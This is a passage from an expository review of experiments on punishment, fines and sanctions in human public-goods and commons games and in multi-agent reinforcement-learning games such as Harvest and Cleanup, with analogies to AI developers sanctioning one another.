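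The experimenters then let players in the 25-token groups fine one another. Players paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents, and they punished more when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to it. Most fines went to those who had put the most into the resource. Groups earned 39% of the maximum before fees and fines, which wiped out the improvement. A few people who had been fined retaliated against the most restrained players, whom they suspected of having fined them.

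Talking raised earnings more than fines did. When 25-token groups could meet before each round, they earned 62% of the maximum without fines, and 10-token groups earned nearly 100%. Angry words about an unknown cheat were often enough to make the cheat comply again. Groups that held a single discussion and could then fine one another earned 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines.

In a last series, six groups with experience of the game could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups agreed on a system and earned 93% of the maximum, with members breaking the agreement 4% of the time. The two groups that reached no agreement earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. The groups were not assigned to have a system or go without one, so some of the gap probably reflects how willing their members already were to cooperate.

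A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, gives less support for fines. It also used a game with nonlinear returns, but peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not people could make informal agreements, and the agreements worked without punishment.

### Contributions to a shared project

The best-known evidence for punishment comes from a simpler game. Each of four people gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes.

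Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage in which players saw one another's contributions and could buy points to punish one another. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, average contributions rose from 7.5 tokens without punishment to 17 with it, and 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the final round. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups each round, average contributions rose from 3.7 to 11.5.

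In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), participants never met the same person twice, so a punisher could not profit from a target's later good behaviour. People still paid to punish low contributors. Each token they spent took 3 from the target. A free rider gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so the other three players could cancel the gain by spending 4 between them. Harvest's fining beam is far harsher than the punishment in any of these experiments, taking 50 from the target for every 1 the punisher spends.

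### A human version of Harvest

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, built a commons much like the one in Harvest. Five people move around a 29-by-29 grid in real time and collect tokens worth 2 cents each, which grow back at a rate that depends on their density. The grid starts with 210 tokens. A group that takes them all right away gets little more than 210 in the four-minute period, while one that keeps the grid half full and clears it just before the end can collect about 665. At any moment a player can give up 1 token to make another player lose 2.

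In the experiment, 165 people played the game in 33 groups. When people could neither chat nor punish each other, groups emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in later periods. Letting them chat by text before a period raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a base of about 298. Letting them punish each other raised it by about 4 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Groups that gained the power to punish after three periods without it took home less than before.

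Each fine cancelled only 2 tokens of over-harvesting, and groups without chat punished only about three times per period, so a fast player could easily gain more from over-harvesting than they lost in fines. Targets also had trouble knowing what they had done wrong, since a fine might be for speed, location or the number of tokens taken. People who had been fined slowed down afterwards in groups that could talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else in groups that could not. Learning agents play far more than six periods, so they have many more chances to connect a fine with what they did before it.

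Punished players retaliated only 13% of the time without chat and 9% with it. But players who could not talk gave fear of retaliation as an important reason for not punishing, so the rate may be low partly because people avoided punishing when they expected retaliation.

Groups that could only talk kept cooperating after the chat ended, but groups that could also punish did not if they had used punishment. Janssen and colleagues think punishing weakened the groups' agreements, though groups with weak agreements may have had more reason to punish.

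### Punishing high contributors

Nearly all the early punishment experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend 1 token to take 3 away from another member of the group. Players did not learn who had punished them.

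Herrmann and colleagues count a punishment as antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
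| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat cooperated slightly more than students in Boston. When punishment was possible, the average contribution nearly doubled in Boston and stayed the same in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. In five cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to cooperation.

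People punished free riders about equally harshly in every city. In Boston, for instance, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. The treatment of everyone else varied, and in some cities people punished those who had contributed as much as they had, or more, as harshly as free riders. A low contributor in such a city has little to gain by contributing more. Punished free riders did raise their contributions less in cities with more of this antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87).

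Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge the most likely motive. Across the whole sample, people who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Since they did not know who had punished them, they could only target the most likely suspects, the high contributors. When each city was analysed separately, the pattern was clearly significant in only seven of the 16, so revenge is probably not the only motive. Punishment took three times as much from the target as from the punisher, which would appeal to anyone who wanted to finish with more than the others. Some players may have resented generous contributors for making them look bad, or distrusted strangers in general. Others may have punished people who contributed the same modest amount as they did, to push them to give more. Rand and Nowak's model suggests that antisocial punishment can also benefit the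 punisher when there is no grudge.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment works best alongside trusted courts and police, so it may be a poor substitute where those institutions are missing. They base this on correlations across 16 groups of students, from cities such as Boston and Muscat that differ in many other ways. The result is still discouraging for an AI industry that hopes to police itself because public regulation is weak.

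### When the target can hit back

In most of these experiments the target of a punishment cannot identify the punisher. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. Players learned who had punished them and could punish those people in return, at the same rising price. He also ran control sessions without the extra stage. Average contributions, again out of 20, were:

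| Groups | Can targets hit back? | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | No | 6.4 | 14.8 |
| Same members throughout | Yes | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| New members each round | No | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| New members each round | Yes | 3.6 | 3.8 |

In groups that stayed together, targets retaliated after 30% of the 91 punishments. About 85% of these retaliatory punishments were at least as large as the original, and 41% were larger. In the reshuffled groups, targets retaliated after 25% of 136 punishments.

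Participants retaliated in only about a quarter of cases, but this was enough to change the outcome. People punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although there was more free riding to punish. Punishment was also less effective. Only 30% of those punished raised their contributions afterwards, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups. Most of those who didn't retaliate didn't contribute more either, perhaps because they expected the punishers to give up. One participant spent heavily on punishment, assigning 77 points over the ten rounds, but didn't raise cooperation in his group and finally cut his own contribution too. By the last round, average contributions in the stable groups had fallen to 2.7 tokens.

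Reshuffled groups also earned less than they had without punishment in nine of the ten rounds, and stable groups did so in six. The samples were small, with only six stable groups in the main experiment, but the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports that cooperators become less willing to punish, cooperation breaks down and groups earn less than they would without punishment.

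Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated revenge from the punishment of people who fail to punish, the latter being a test of Axelrod's metanorm in humans. Participants did both. Punishing non-punishers raised contributions, but revenge lowered them by more. With five successive rounds of unrestricted punishment, groups ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

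Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), however, gave players fixed identifiers and found that cooperation with counter-punishment was no lower than in earlier experiments without it. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could counter-punish. Comparing separate experiments is a weak test of whether counter-punishment does harm, but the benefit of communication matches what Ostrom and Janssen found in their commons games.

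### Earnings over longer games

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had students play repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas with a third option, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner. The option raised cooperation but not average earnings, and the highest earners tended to respond to defection by defecting rather than punishing. Bad luck may explain part of this correlation, since players who meet more defectors earn less and have more to punish. Defecting in response to defection failed, however, in Han and colleagues' short AI race.

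A second reply is that these games end too soon. Punishment is expensive while people are learning what it is for, but once the threat works, they rarely need to carry it out. In *The long-run benefits of punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton had groups play for 50 rounds, and by the later rounds the groups that could punish were earning more than those that could not.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, tested whether this holds when people can retaliate. Thirty groups of four played for 30 rounds. Ten groups had no punishment, and ten had one anonymous chance to punish per round. In the other ten, players had permanent identification numbers and could keep punishing one another within a round as long as they had the tokens.

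In the second half of the game, groups with anonymous punishment earned 27.7 tokens per person per round, compared with 22.7 for groups without punishment. Groups with open-ended punishment earned 24.3, which was not significantly more than groups without punishment. The open-ended groups contributed almost as much as the anonymous groups, 12.5 tokens each compared with 14.8. Average earnings before punishment in this game are $20 + 0.6c$, where $c$ is the average contribution, so the open-ended groups earned about 27.5 before punishment and lost roughly 3.2 tokens per person per round to it. The anonymous groups lost about 1.2. Some members of the open-ended groups were feuding, and spending on punishment showed no sign of declining.

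AI developers resemble the open-ended groups more than the anonymous ones. There are few of them, they know one another, and a sanctioned company will usually know who imposed the sanction.

The largest experiment so far suggests that punishment's effect on earnings depends on the game's design. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features of the game and tested 360 combinations with about 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of whether earnings rose or fell, and the number of rounds also mattered.

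### Sanctions in lasting commons

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed for generations. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states* (Ostrom, 2010), lists graduated sanctions among the features that the durable ones shared. These penalties start very low and rise if the same person keeps breaking the rule. In her account, an offender learns from a small first penalty that someone is watching, and everyone else is reassured that they are not the only ones complying. Starting low also allows for mistakes and for people who break a rule in a bad year, who might become hostile if fined heavily.

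Some of these communities also made rule-breakers compensate the people who enforced the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes Japanese villages whose patrols could demand cash and saké from people they caught breaking the rules of the common land. Unlike punishers in Harvest, the patrols kept what they collected.

The field evidence comes from comparing institutions that survived with ones that failed, so it cannot isolate the effect of graduated sanctions. The survivors often had other things in common, such as stable membership and rules that users had written themselves and could easily monitor. A light first penalty also suits a commons where one offence does little damage and the offender can do better next time, as when a villager cuts too much hay. A warning is of little use if an AI developer's first serious breach causes a disaster.

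## Learned punishment in Harvest and Cleanup

Unlike the villagers Ostrom described, who had rules before they punished anyone for breaking them, the agents in Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest have no rules and no way to communicate, and they start without knowing what their beam is for. Each of the twelve agents learns separately, and its only reward is the apples it eats. Any punishment in this game therefore has to be learned by trial and error.

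### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Each agent estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. At the start of training, it moves entirely at random. Later, it makes about one move in ten at random and otherwise chooses the move with the highest estimate, so it still tries the beam occasionally.

An agent that trains alone on a small map learns to leave enough apples for regrowth and achieves close to the best possible harvest. The learning method can therefore handle the delay between leaving an apple and eating its replacements, but problems arise when other agents are present.

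With twelve agents on an open map, apples stay plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents at first find apples by chance and gradually learn to head for the densest areas. Tagging a neighbour (hitting it with the time-out beam) brings no benefit while apples are plentiful, and the agents soon learn not to do it. The group's harvest in this phase is close to the highest it ever reaches.

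From around episode 900, the agents are each so skilled at finding apples that together they strip the map too fast for the apples to recover. At the worst point, the last apple typically disappears about 500 steps into an episode, and the group collects less than half of what it did when its members moved at random.

The harvest begins to recover near episode 1,500. When apples are scarce, an agent that tags a neighbour can eat the apples the neighbour was about to take. Agents learn this when apples are extremely scarce, then gradually start tagging when apples are more plentiful too. The harvest ends slightly above its early level, while the average number of agents in play keeps falling.

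### Why tagging is not yet punishment

Perolat and colleagues suggest that tagging helps by reducing the number of harvesters, which is a simpler explanation than a group learning to police its commons. If each of the twelve agents is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode, it misses 250 steps, so on average only nine agents are on the map. The apples may regrow fast enough to sustain nine agents even if none of them ever deliberately leaves an apple unpicked.

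An agent that tags whoever is closest to the apples it wants will tag restrained agents about as often as over-harvesters, so restraint offers no protection. A restrained agent may be the more likely target, because it stands near apples it has chosen not to eat. Perolat and colleagues tracked how often agents were out of the game but not whom the agents tagged, so their results don't rule out some deterrence. But the agents' rewards give them no reason to prefer over-harvesters as targets.

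Perolat and colleagues also ran the game with tagging disabled. The agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and on average they collected their apples considerably earlier than agents with the beam did. The beam therefore protects the stock, but this run cannot show how, because disabling the beam eliminates both the removal of competitors and any deterrence. A run that removed agents at random, at the same rate as tagging had, would have separated the two effects.

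Self-interest also leads to more tagging than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram comparing a policy that tags with one that does not. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by tagging no matter how many others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to tag. The group earned most when five of the twelve tagged. Similarly, an AI developer that got a rival cut off from its chip supplier would gain whether or not the rival had broken a safety rule, so its willingness to act would be weak evidence that the rival had broken one.

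### Territories and inequality

The lone armed agent could harvest its territory sustainably because, much like the agent that trained alone, it could expect to eat whatever grew from the apples it spared. The other eleven could not expect this in the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues compare the armed agent's territory to private property, and note that some lobster fishers defend territories and that people in a similar laboratory game have divided up the space.

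They then gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. Extra entrances, or no walls, made it harder to exclude others and removed this inequality. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if apples grew back faster in one region, which made that region the one worth guarding.

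Versions of Harvest with walled rooms remain a standard test. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma games for learning agents, includes one with two rooms, each with a single entrance, and another in which particular players have to defend a room.

### A rebuilt Harvest that did not recover

The recovery may not be a general result. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, rebuilt Harvest with ten agents that use the same kind of learning algorithm and carry a time-out beam. The harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent early in training and then declined to roughly 50. The average time at which agents collected their apples fell from about step 480 to step 260. Wu reports no later recovery, although training continued beyond episode 5,000. The two versions differ in group size, map and viewing distance, any of which could explain the different results.

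Wu's main experiment adds reputations. Every agent rates the others it can see, giving a bad mark for eating one of the last two apples in view and a good mark for standing next to one of them without eating it. If no apples are in view, every agent nearby gets a bad mark. An agent also gets a bad mark for firing at another with a good reputation, but firing at one with a bad reputation doesn't affect the shooter's reputation. The experiment adds each agent's average rating to its reward at every step.

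With reputations, the average harvest rose above 110 apples per agent, and agents spent less time out of the game. Wu also measured the share of hits that landed on agents with bad reputations, which Perolat and colleagues did not. This share was lowest when reputations played no part in the game and highest when all agents pooled their ratings, but pooling also made harvests less equal. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation throughout the group may be timed out repeatedly and get few chances to restore it.

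The time-outs probably explain only a small part of the larger harvest. An agent with a perfect reputation gets a bonus worth one apple at every step, which over an episode adds up to far more than the 110 apples it eats. A bad reputation is therefore a severe sanction in itself, and agents lose nothing by imposing it. That removes the second-order free-rider problem, but only because Wu wrote the rules for good conduct into the game. Agents also always report their opinions truthfully, and Wu acknowledges that strategic agents could spread false assessments of competitors.

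### Envy and guilt as reasons to act

A selfish agent can gain by giving another agent a time-out, because this removes a competitor, but a fined agent can keep eating. Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five ordinary learners failed in both Harvest and Cleanup even though every agent could fine the others.

They then changed the agents' motives, using a model of *inequity aversion* that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had developed to explain why people give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. At each step, agent $i$ learns from the following reward instead of from its apples and fines alone:

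$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s ordinary reward, $N$ is the number of agents and $e_i$ is a running score of agent $i$'s recent earnings. The score is necessary because agents eat at different moments, and comparing their rewards at a single step would make whoever had just eaten seem better off than the others. The update rule is $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$, so old earnings fade at a rate set by $\gamma\lambda$.

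The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues liken the first to envy and the second to guilt. Their best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

Suppose an envious agent has a score of 3, one neighbour has 7 and the other three agents have 2 each. The envy term takes $\frac{5}{4}\times 4 = 5$ points from the agent at every step. If it fines the neighbour, its own score falls to 2 and the neighbour's to −43. Nobody is ahead of it any more, so the penalty disappears until the neighbour's score recovers. A selfish agent would only lose by imposing the fine, but the envious agent makes up the loss within one step.

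### One envious agent in Harvest

In Harvest, a single envious agent was enough to police four selfish ones. It fined them for stripping a patch, and they learned restraint. Guilt helped much less in this game, and even a group of five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones.

With policing, the agents ate many more apples than before, but Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. Each hit destroys 51 points, which cancels the gain from 51 extra apples. Punishment in human public goods games can likewise raise contributions without raising earnings.

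The envy term also contains nothing about apples or patches. An envious agent fines whoever is ahead, and this protects the commons in Harvest because an agent that strips a patch moves ahead at that moment. The envious agent would have the same incentive to fine an agent that got ahead through careful harvesting. Hughes and colleagues mention another way policing can work by coincidence. The other agents may learn to keep away from the policing agent, which in Harvest can mean harvesting less.

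The same distinction matters for AI developers. A company that wants to hold back whichever rival is ahead will sometimes act against a reckless one, but it would also act against a careful one that was leading on merit.

### Why guilt works in Cleanup and envy does not

In Cleanup the results were reversed. Envious agents cooperated no more than selfish ones. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high total reward without losing any to fines.

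A guilty agent in the orchard is penalized for having more than the others. Cleaning the river ends the penalty quickly because it produces apples for the others to eat, so trial and error leads the agent towards cleaning. A fine doesn't direct the agent towards cleaning in this way, because an agent that loses 50 points while eating apples may instead learn to eat fewer or to avoid the shooter.

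Hughes and colleagues add an argument about how cooperation gets started. Suppose that in the short run each cooperator earns $c$ and each defector earns $d$, with $d > c$, and that $x$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. If guilt has weight $w$, a defector's reward falls to

$$d - w\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}.$$

This is less than $c$ when $x/N > 1/w$. With $w = 2$, for example, cooperating becomes the better choice once more than half of the group already does it. (The weight $w$ is not the same as $\beta$, because the running scores add up earnings over many steps.) Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation, but only if several agents already cooperate. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents meet this condition early in training in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where they learn to over-harvest first. Policing, by contrast, develops only if there are defectors to fine early on.

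The threshold also shows why guilt is fragile. Agents without guilt can exploit those who have it, and Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked only when it was present throughout the group. A single envious agent, however, changed the behaviour of four selfish ones because it could impose losses on them.

To find out why the extra terms helped, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties until some time after the inequality arose. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of guilt. In Harvest, effective policing developed only if the envy penalty coincided with the over-harvesting. The agents still had a motive to avoid inequality, but they could no longer connect the penalty with what was happening on the map. Envy and guilt thus work as an early warning, giving agents an immediate penalty when the loss itself is hundreds of steps away.

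An agent that cannot link a penalty to its cause may not respond to it at all. This is a more serious problem than discounting, which only makes a delayed fine count for less. Companies can read a rule and anticipate a penalty, so delay should weaken deterrence less among AI developers than in Harvest.

### A test with two agents

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in both games with the same fines. In Cleanup, every pair lost points at first because untrained agents fire at random. All the pairs, including those with envy and guilt, quickly learned not to punish each other. The table gives each pair's total reward per 1,000-step episode.

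| What each agent tries to maximize | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 120 | 490 |
| The average reward of the pair | 180 | 580 |
| Its own reward, with envy and guilt | 140 | 430 |
| A mix of both agents' future rewards that favours equality | 310 | 720 |

The agents with envy and guilt did little better than selfish agents in Cleanup, where their results also varied widely between runs, and did worse in Harvest. These results do not directly contradict Hughes and colleagues, because experiments with two agents cannot test whether one envious agent can police four others. In addition, the cleaning beam failed half the time in this version of Cleanup, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed.

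However, inequity aversion protects a commons from an agent that takes more than its neighbours, but not from a group whose members all take too much. In Harvest, the selfish pairs depleted the apples while earning almost exactly the same as each other, so there was almost no inequality to trigger envy or guilt. Similarly, if every AI developer skipped the same safety test, a company that watched only for rivals gaining an advantage would have no reason to object.

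Wei and colleagues got their best results from agents that valued each other's future rewards directly. In Cleanup, both agents in such a pair cleaned in nine runs out of ten. These agents rarely punished free riders. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation because punishment matters so much in human cooperation.

### Making punishment automatic

Giving ordinary learners a way to punish often fails outside Harvest and Cleanup too. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested several standard learning methods in four other small dilemma games. In one game, two agents collect coins of two colours, one colour for each agent. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. With most of the methods, agents kept taking each other's coins even though they could punish. One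 method rewarded agents for punishing, and both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It then punishes those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. If the target does not improve, the agent punishes it less often and so loses less of its own reward on fines that achieve nothing.

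With this method the pair earned 24.6 points in the coin game. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so that the fines no longer tracked the harm, the pair earned 0.01. In a game where four agents share the work of clearing snow, the same change cut the group's reward from 120 to 32. Making the fines track the harm mattered far more than the rule for giving up on unresponsive targets, which made almost no difference when all the agents used the method.

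The method prevents second-order free riding by using a fixed formula to determine when an agent punishes. The agent loses reward each time it punishes, but it cannot learn to leave punishment to others. The results therefore show that well-aimed punishment works if agents are required to carry it out, but not that selfish agents would choose to do so.

### Defectors built into the tests

Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, places newly trained agents among bots they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a Harvest test that puts fourteen agents with two bots that over-harvest and readily use the time-out beam. The agents are meant to harvest sustainably and tag any bot that comes too close to a patch. A harder test has ten agents and six such bots.

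*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses five agents and two bots and varies how aggressive the bots are. One pair of bots tags nearby agents quickly. Another pair over-harvests but never tags, because its developers strongly penalized use of the beam during training. Comparing the two tests shows how much harder it is to guard a patch when the offenders can retaliate.

These bots do not punish, so any enforcement has to come from the agents under test. Because the bots have finished training before they meet those agents, tagging protects a patch mainly by keeping the bots away from it. An agent can therefore do well by excluding intruders, as Perolat and colleagues' armed agent did, without deterring anyone.

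### A central regulator

The alternative is to have a central regulator punish agents, instead of having them punish each other. Cheang, Brandão and Sichman (2022), in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, added a regulator that is itself a learning agent. Their commons has no map, and five players take turns drawing up to 1,500 units from a shared stock $R$, which grows by $0.3R(1-R/50{,}000)$ after each round of turns. The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, by 3,750 units a round, or 750 per player.

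The regulator sets a limit $l$ on what a player may take in a turn, and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the fine. A player that takes $c$ units, more than the limit, pays

$$(c-l)(\lambda+1).$$

An agent gains $c-l$ by breaking the limit, so any $\lambda$ above zero makes the breach unprofitable. The regulator detects every breach, so the probability $q$ in the deterrence condition is 1. Finding the right limit is the hard part. The regulator learns it by trial and error, and its reward rises with the group's total consumption.

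The players exhausted the stock early in each episode without the regulator, and at first they did the same with it. Around episode 500 the regulator learned that a lower limit increased total consumption, and the players began to comply. By the end of training it had moved the limit close to 750, and consumption was approaching the theoretical maximum of 750,000 units per episode.

Cheang, José and Sichman (2025) ran each variant ten times in a follow-up, *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*. Groups did better when the regulator could revise the rules every 50 or 100 turns than when it could do so only every 200 or 500. The most frequent revisions led to the highest consumption, about 600,000 units, but consumption then fell by a third late in training, possibly because the learning became unstable. Multipliers of 2 and 3 worked better than 0.5 and 1,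 although all four make over-consumption unprofitable. Cheang and colleagues suggest that a larger fine gives the players a clearer signal to learn from. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain.

Other researchers have given central authorities similar powers in the grid games. In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), an authority taxes apples in a seven-agent Harvest at one of three rates, depending on how many apples the agent has collected in the past ten steps. This discourages fast harvesting, but an agent that slowly eats the last apple in a patch is taxed at only the lowest rate. In Cleanup, the authority can separately adjust the rewards for harvesting, cleaning and everything else, so it can reward agents for cleaning, which peers with only a fining beam cannot do. The planner in *LOPT* (2023) likewise learns both taxes and allowances, to make each agent's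 reward reflect the harm and benefit it causes others.

A regulator of this kind does not have to persuade players to give up reward to punish others, and it has no grudges or territory of its own. But its designers give it accurate information, fines that no player can refuse and a reward that matches the group's welfare. Cheang and colleagues warn that a badly designed regulator, or one whose designer has the wrong incentives, could use the same powers to lead the group to a bad outcome.

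## Arbitrary rules and the punishment of cooperators among learning agents

Cheang and colleagues' regulator both sets the rules and collects the fines, but a group can also split these jobs. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the law, and private individuals enforced it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a game with the same division of labour for *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). The game's program defines which acts are wrong and makes offenders visible, and the agents decide whether to punish them. Because the program tracks offenders, the researchers could count how often agents punished the wrong target.

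### A poisonous berry

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, collect berries on a small grid for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. They grow back fast enough that the agents hardly compete for them, so this game is not a commons dilemma. One colour is poisonous. Eating it has no effect for 100 steps, but after that every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point.

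Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, eating a poisonous berry early in the episode reduces the value of the agent's later rewards by about 11.5 points, nearly three times what it gained from the berry. The agent would do better not to eat it. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries and cannot see which one was poisonous.

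People face similar problems, and a rule can protect people or agents who don't know what it is for. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American communities that add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. Most of the cooks can't explain the practice except as a tradition.

In the game, an agent that breaks the rule against eating the poisonous berry immediately changes colour. The others can see this mark but the offender cannot. (If it could, it would learn which berry was forbidden without anyone having to punish it.) A hit from another agent's beam removes the mark. The points gained or lost depend on whether the target was marked:

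| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Change in the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |

The beam always takes 20 points from its user, but a hit on a marked agent brings 35 points back. If a share $p$ of an agent's hits land on marked targets, punishing pays when

$$15p > 20(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above 0.57, leaving aside the time spent chasing and aiming. An agent tempted by a forbidden berry stands to gain 4 points at most, so a fine of 35 deters it if the probability of being hit is above about 0.11.

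Even correct punishment lowers the group's total, so it benefits the group only if it changes behaviour. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats, so a correct hit has to keep agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned before the group breaks even.

Agents gain from punishing offenders, so the experiment has no second-order free-rider problem. It tests whether agents can learn to punish accurately when they have an incentive to.

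### The order in which agents learn

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with no rule, 15 with the useful rule against eating the poisonous berry, and 15 with both that rule and an arbitrary one against eating a harmless berry of another colour. Eating either forbidden berry led to the same mark, and punishing either violation brought the same reward, so the agents could not tell from the punishments which rule mattered.

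The agents act at random at first but soon stop hitting unmarked targets. Then they get better at hitting marked ones, and correct punishments increase steeply. They start to avoid forbidden berries only after punishment has become reliable, and punishments become rarer as offences do. The populations with no rule never learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

At first, the populations with the arbitrary rule ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more, as expected with twice as many berries forbidden. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than the populations with one rule, and they spent less time poisoned throughout.

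Populations with the arbitrary rule earned a higher total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a statistically significant gain in three, or in two (the third and fourth) after correcting for multiple comparisons. By the end of training, these populations were no better off, perhaps because they were still losing points when the pointless rule was enforced. Köster and colleagues also suggest that some agents avoided poison clumsily, for example by moving more slowly and eating less of everything.

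The arbitrary rule also appeared to reduce the punishment of agents that had done nothing wrong. All the populations quickly learned to spare unmarked agents, but some with only the useful rule later went back to hitting them often, while none with the arbitrary rule did. This finding is less certain than the others, because such relapses are common when neural networks learn by reinforcement, and because the follow-up, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), does not report them among its results.

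### Practice at punishing

Köster and colleagues explain why a pointless rule helps by distinguishing between enforcing a rule and obeying it. An agent that has learned to recognize a marked neighbour, chase it and hit it can use that skill whichever rule the neighbour broke. Obedience doesn't transfer in this way, because an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The arbitrary rule produces more offenders, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, everyone can learn more easily which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, give the same explanation and note that the result depends on enforcement being a skill that takes training.

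To test this, Köster and colleagues compared populations that had the same rules. Among the 15 with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps tended to spend less time poisoned in the next 200 million (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations that also had the arbitrary rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.50) and narrowly missed statistical significance, perhaps because all of them punished a lot.

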